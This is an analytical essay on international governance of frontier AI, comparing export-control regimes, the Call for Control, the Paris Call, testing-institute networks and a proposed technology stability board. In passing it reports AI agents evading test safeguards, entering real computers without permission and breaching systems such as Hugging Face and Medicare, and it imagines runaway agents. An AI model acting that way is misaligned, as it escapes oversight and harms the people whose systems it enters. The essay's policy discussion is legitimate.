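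The speed of AI progress is the hardest difference to overcome. Adding an item to the Wassenaar control lists can take three years. At the rate estimated by the UN's scientific panel, the complexity of the tasks AI can complete would double five to nine times in that period, growing roughly 35-fold to 500-fold. A control written around the best model at the start would be badly out of date by the end. Members could instead describe dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, and let technical staff update the tests. They would then have to trust those staff with decisions that Wassenaar members still make by consensus.

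## Can an open coalition combine the advantages of both?

The founders of an open coalition can publish a text without waiting for the most reluctant state. Outsiders can then sign it, while secret work stays in smaller groups. For example, a coalition could publish a rule that developers must report serious incidents within three days, while only the affected governments see the reports.

Governments launched two texts of this kind on frontier AI within seven weeks in autumn 2026. Finland and Norway presented the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September, and France followed with the Paris Call for AI safety and security in November. The United States and China have signed neither.

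### The case for several overlapping institutions

In 2011 the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor described how governments had dealt with climate change through several institutions rather than one. A UN convention covered greenhouse gases in general, a separate treaty on the ozone layer restricted some of the same gases, the World Bank ran funds for poorer countries, and large emitters met in clubs of their own. Keohane and Victor called this a regime complex, meaning a set of loosely linked institutions that deal with related parts of a problem, with none in charge of the others.

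They thought governments had good reasons for this. Climate change involves several problems, such as cutting emissions, paying for adaptation and assessing the science, and each needs different participants. Governments also wanted different things and were unsure what deep cuts would cost, so few would accept one comprehensive deal. With separate institutions, governments could make progress on one problem while another was stuck, and change one set of rules without reopening the rest.

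Keohane and Victor, who did not claim that every such collection works, proposed judging one by whether its parts fit together, its rules are clear, its institutions are accountable, and its arrangements are durable, well informed and fair. The forums on frontier AI do best on information, mainly because of the UN's scientific panel, and worst on clear rules, because they have hardly any rules.

The comparison with climate may not hold for every AI risk. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so an agreement among half of the emitters still reduces the damage. Some AI risks may depend on the least careful developer, in which case an agreement that leaves out one important country could achieve much less.

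Overlap also causes problems, the first of which is duplication. An AI company whose agent breaks into a foreign hospital's network might have to report it to the EU's AI Office, a channel between Washington and Beijing, and whatever the two new coalitions create, each with its own form and definition of "serious". The company could spend the first day after the break-in filling in forms. A small country with three officials who understand frontier models cannot send them to every meeting.

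Governments and companies can also choose the forum with the weakest requirements. Suppose one coalition requires outsiders to test a model and another accepts the developer's own report. A government that dislikes outside tests can join the second and still tell its voters that it has signed an international agreement on AI safety.

The third drawback is that founders may soften the text to get more signatures. They can prevent this by letting newcomers sign the text but not change it. Newcomers then have no say over the rules, which is what developing countries disliked about the Australia Group. If everyone can renegotiate the text, it may become vaguer on security as more countries sign, as the AI summit declarations did.

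### The Call for Control

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched their initiative at UN headquarters on Monday 21 September, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Some reports, including Karadeglija's, give the date as Tuesday 22 September, but the Finnish president's office had published the full text of the joint statement on Monday afternoon.

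In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories cite recent AI systems that evaded test safeguards and entered real computers without permission. They want AI to remain "under human direction, oversight and control", and make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before they deploy a model, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
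- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

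The first request is odd, because a company cannot make a test mandatory for its competitors. Only governments can do that, and the signatories did not promise to. Tests before deployment would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Rules would also need to cover the safety of the tests.

The third request is the most ambitious. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But nuclear inspectors have treaties that specify what they must count and oblige governments to let them in. The Call creates no agency or testing regime and does not specify the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The new institution would therefore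 begin by trying to define those thresholds, which the summits had already failed to do.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined by the launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland's president and prime minister both joined, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

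This list is more varied than any closed group could produce. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates later signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains with the United States, while Kazakhstan is a founder of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The list also includes Kenya and South Africa, although a 2024 UN count found that most African countries were in no AI initiative. Støre and Stubb apparently got around the division between the American and Chinese camps by asking for something that didn't require either camp to give anything up.

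Hindustan Times notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were all missing at the launch. These countries have the most to give up, because the United States and China have most of the leading developers, France has Mistral AI, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Some signatories have AI companies, including Canada with Cohere, but none has a developer at the level of OpenAI or Anthropic. In the Call, governments that face the risks are therefore mostly appealing to governments and companies that could reduce them.

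The Call remains open to leaders of other countries. In October, leaders from 31 countries, eleven more than had signed in September, reportedly took part in an online meeting about the initiative, with work by experts to follow. Leaders can attend a meeting without endorsing the Call, so it is unclear from the attendance how many signatories it has gained. The experts' work will matter more than the number of countries if they define a threshold or a reportable incident.

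António Guterres welcomed the Call and repeated its request for an institution. He also encouraged experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to work with the UN's scientific panel, WAM reported. This would be a sensible way to limit duplication, because the panel has already defined loss of control and could advise on thresholds, although its mandate does not allow it to negotiate them.

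### The Paris meeting and the Paris Call

President Macron brought together about 50 people on 9 November, many of them by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports the Élysée's account of who attended. The participants included heads of state or government from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also took part, as did representatives of the UN and the OECD, executives from seven companies, and researchers including Yoshua Bengio.

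Fewer governments signed the declaration. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the list of signatories published by the Canadian prime minister's office. The list names the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies, three more than the Élysée counted at the meeting: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil society organisations also signed, including Bengio's LawZero and the French institute Ifri.

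Four of the governments that took part in the meeting did not sign, so Macron overstated the agreement when he wrote afterward, "We secured commitments from everyone on three priorities" (as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026).

| Government | Call for Control, September | Paris meeting | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Took part | Signed |
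| France | Not at launch | Host | Signed |
| Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Not at launch | Took part | Did not sign |
| United States | No | Treasury secretary took part | Did not sign |
| China | No | Not on the list | Did not sign |
| The other 15 countries in the Call | Signed | Not on the list | Not on the first list |

Japan's position is slightly uncertain. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the governments that endorsed the text, but the Canadian government's list does not. Sakana AI is a Japanese company, which may explain the confusion. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). That might be why she did not sign, though she did not say so.

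Five of the six governments that signed the Paris Call had already signed the Call for Control, so France was the only new state. The more important addition was the companies. In September governments had asked developers to act, and in November some developers made promises themselves. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed without the US government. An open coalition can include companies in this way more easily than a treaty organisation, where they can take part only as guests.

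### What the signatories promised

The Paris signatories presented their text as a continuation of earlier work. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) mentions the Hiroshima process, the companies' commitments at Seoul, the G7 meeting at Evian, the Security Council briefing and the Call for Control. The signatories also state that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They commit themselves to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to clearer responsibilities, and to better warnings. ABC Color gives the fullest account of who promised what:

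| Subject | Governments | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Help build a common framework covering cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control | Help build it, and make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate models |
| Publication | Help create a public repository of non-sensitive results in standard formats | Contribute to it, and disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks |
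| Incidents | Strengthen early warnings; plan secure channels for whistleblowers | Strengthen early warnings and incident reports |
| Responsibility | Clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders | Create ways to interrupt a model; strengthen internal oversight |

The whistleblower channels may be the most useful promise for governments that lack information. When OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August, it did not write to Australia for a month. With a secure channel, an employee who thought the delay was dangerous could have warned an official directly. She would have needed to know that the official could protect her, though, and the governments have not yet explained how they would protect an employee in California.

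Readers who compare models in the public repository might see mostly reassuring results, because signatories will publish only results that are not sensitive, and the worrying results are the sensitive ones. For example, testers can publish a finding that a model gives no real help with making a virus, but if it does help, they should keep the details private. The signatories could reduce this bias by publishing a short notice for every test, including those whose results they withhold, so that readers would at least know which results are missing.

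Developers have promised ways to interrupt their models, but nobody else gains the power to order an interruption. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* notes that the declaration names no international authority for this and does not solve the problem of stopping a system that runs on many servers. That problem is worse for models whose weights anyone can download, including some from Mistral and Black Forest Labs.

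How much access independent evaluators will get is also undecided. Researchers want to examine models without restrictions, while companies argue that too much openness would expose trade secrets and weaknesses, according to Diario Huarpe. For now, developers control access. Washington also has some control, because signing the Paris Call would not protect OpenAI or Anthropic from another US request to withhold models from Britain's institute.

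### "Lacks teeth"

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French AI safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as too weak. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. A company could test its model, publish the results, report that the model was dangerous and still release it without breaking its commitments.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the contents were "what we need", but that voluntary promises had failed before because there were no regulators to follow them up. The Élysée announced neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews.

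The criticism is fair, but it applies to nearly every text on frontier AI except the EU's law. The Seoul commitments of 2024 are a better comparison. They already included a promise not to deploy models that exceeded a company's own risk thresholds. The Paris Call is broader, since it covers incidents, whistleblowers and liability, but it seems to add little about when to stop beyond the means of stopping.

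Its reach is limited as well. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that Google, Meta and the Chinese and American governments did not sign, and calls enforcement an unresolved question. Not all ten companies that signed build the kind of model that worries security ministers. Black Forest Labs is known for image generators and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, so their signatures, while welcome, do not make up for Google's absence.

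Macron seems to see voluntary promises as a first stage. In an interview published around the time of the meeting, he said that France would promote European regulation and "push" the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He was talking mainly about protecting children, the subject of a separate charter that companies were about to sign. He said the companies would accept the principle of an audit and certification before a model reaches children. That commitment is stricter than anything reported from the Paris Call, and it suggests that companies will agree to checks before release when public demand is strong enough.

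The EU could turn some of the promises into legal duties for companies that sell there, but the Élysée's list of participants does not mention any EU official. Four days later, EU leaders held their own meeting on AI in Dublin, where they heard from Mistral's chief executive and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has long warned about AI. The leaders wanted to control the risks but also to catch up. Von der Leyen, who had signed the Call for Control, urged Europe to "accelerate" its use of AI and estimated that technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026).

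### The network of institutes

ABC Color reports that the Paris signatories want to use the work of an international network of government testing bodies in developing their tests. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, grew out of the Seoul summit and began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission.

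The network took its new name in December 2025. By then Britain had renamed its institute, and the United States had turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The word "safety" had become awkward in Washington, whereas "measurement" sounds technical and doesn't commit anyone to regulation. The change narrowed the network's stated purpose, but it probably helped to keep in the United States, which has remained more willing to discuss how to test models than how to respond to the results.

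The institutes learned to test together in stages. In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download, for general knowledge, made-up facts and performance in several languages. A second exercise covered ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, to see whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. In the third, in 2025, the institutes tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber security risks.

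Much of what they learned was about how to run tests. Two institutes can run the same test on the same model and get different results because one gave the agent more attempts or translated a prompt differently. Governments need to settle such details before they can agree that a model has crossed a threshold. Otherwise, each could choose the settings that produced the result it preferred.

China is not a member. It presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025. The joint exercises would be a fairly safe way to include China, because testing Swahili safeguards on a public model reveals no secrets. American officials might still object to sharing the tests of cyber skills.

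The network already divides its work as an open coalition is supposed to. The institutes develop methods together and publish reports, while Britain tests unreleased American models under private arrangements with the companies. The weakness is that taking part in the shared work does not give a member the right to test unreleased models. Kenya has belonged to the network from the beginning, but there is no public sign that membership has given it early access to a frontier model.

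### Carney's technology stability board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has suggested a different model. Karadeglija reports that Carney spoke to other leaders in September about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, and that his AI minister, Evan Solomon, then met his foreign counterparts. That may have been the meeting of 18 September. Solomon said Canada was advocating regulation together with its partners. When asked whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to Canadian legislation and the $150 million it is investing in Bengio's work.

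Carney has not published a design, but the name strongly suggests the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 leaders created the FSB in London in April 2009, during the financial crisis, by enlarging a forum that the G7 had founded in 1999. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The United States, China and Russia all belong. Six regional groups consult about 70 other countries, which do not have a vote.

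The FSB's charter creates no legal rights or obligations. The FSB decides by consensus, and it leaves much of the technical work to specialist committees, such as the Basel committee, which writes standards for how much capital banks must hold. Each member then puts the standards into its own law. Members also review one another's progress, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do, and the FSB publishes the reports. It also publishes a yearly list of about 30 banks whose failure could damage the global financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital.

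The secret work happens in smaller groups. Each of the largest banks has a crisis management group, in which the regulator from its home country meets those from the main countries where it operates. They share confidential information and plan what to do if the bank fails. A regulator in this group has to trust only the few FSB members that have a reason to know the bank's secrets, not the whole membership.

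An AI version could work similarly. American officials would lead the group for OpenAI, and governments whose hospitals or public agencies were exposed to its models would have seats. They would agree in advance whom the company should call and when. Australia might then have heard about the Medicare breach sooner, and by telephone. Members of the wider board could review one another's testing institutes and publish a list of developers that need extra safeguards, such as stronger isolation of test systems.

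Other parts would be hard to transfer:

- **Legal power at home.** Bank regulators could already inspect banks and withdraw their licences before the FSB existed. Few governments have such powers over AI developers, and the United States, which would matter most, has no licensing system for frontier models.
- **Something to measure.** Capital is a sum of money that an accountant can check, and it absorbs losses when a bank makes a mistake. There is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is, and no reserve that absorbs the damage when an agent escapes.
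- **Time.** Governments completed the main package of bank capital rules in 2017 and promised to apply it from January 2023. The United States, the EU and Britain all missed that date. A delay of this length would cover several generations of AI models.

Crisis groups also don't guarantee that a government will keep to the plan. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, Swiss officials had a plan they had worked on with foreign regulators, but they arranged a sale to UBS instead. The preparation was still useful because the officials knew each other, but under pressure the Swiss government chose what suited it best. An American government facing a runaway agent would probably do the same.

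Smaller countries have long complained that they get no seat in a bank's crisis group when its local branch is vital to their economy but trivial to the bank. They could have the same complaint about AI. An American developer might have few customers in Peru, yet its model could run Peru's largest hospital network. Basing membership on the size of the risk to each country, rather than the size of its market, would be fairer but would make the groups bigger.

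Carney's model has a clear advantage over an atomic energy agency for AI because governments would not need to ratify a treaty and each would keep its own regulator. That might make a board easier for the United States to accept. Judging by the FSB, though, acceptance depends on shared alarm, since the G20 created the FSB after a crisis that had frightened every member at once.

### Britain, the G20 and the Miami summit

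The G20 is the obvious place to found such a board because it founded the last one. Britain has promised to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027. At the Paris meeting, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, Libnanews reports. He wants to promote international standards and the use of AI against cancer and dementia. The medical uses give countries without AI companies a reason to take part, but they could crowd out security, as happened at the summits after Seoul.

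Burnham would be trying to lead the effort without having signed either call. This may have been deliberate, because if Britain wants the United States to accept a G20 text, it helps not to have endorsed an institution that President Trump rejected at the UN. But not signing leaves the host without a public position on the main proposals.

Agreement would be hard to reach in the G20, which works by consensus. Britain would need the support of every member, including the United States, China and Russia. Of the 19 member countries, Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey signed the Call for Control at its launch, and Canada and France signed the Paris Call. The other 13 were on neither list.

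The American administration objects to international bodies with authority over American companies, but not to every kind of cooperation. Bessent joined the Paris discussion and supports talks with China about testing. Britain's best chance may therefore be a modest G20 text on common test methods and a list of emergency contacts, with the institute network doing the technical work. Britain could leave the proposed institution to the governments that want it.

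Before that, Trump will host the G20 leaders in Miami in mid-December. In December 2025, the United States named deregulation, energy and new technology as the themes of its presidency and said it would not invite South Africa. Cyril Ramaphosa, who signed the Call, would therefore be absent. A group that includes both American and Chinese leaders could at least confirm the incident channel that the two governments have been discussing since September. If the United States blocks any mention of oversight, the governments that favour oversight can publish their own text, but it would apply to the American companies only if they chose to sign.
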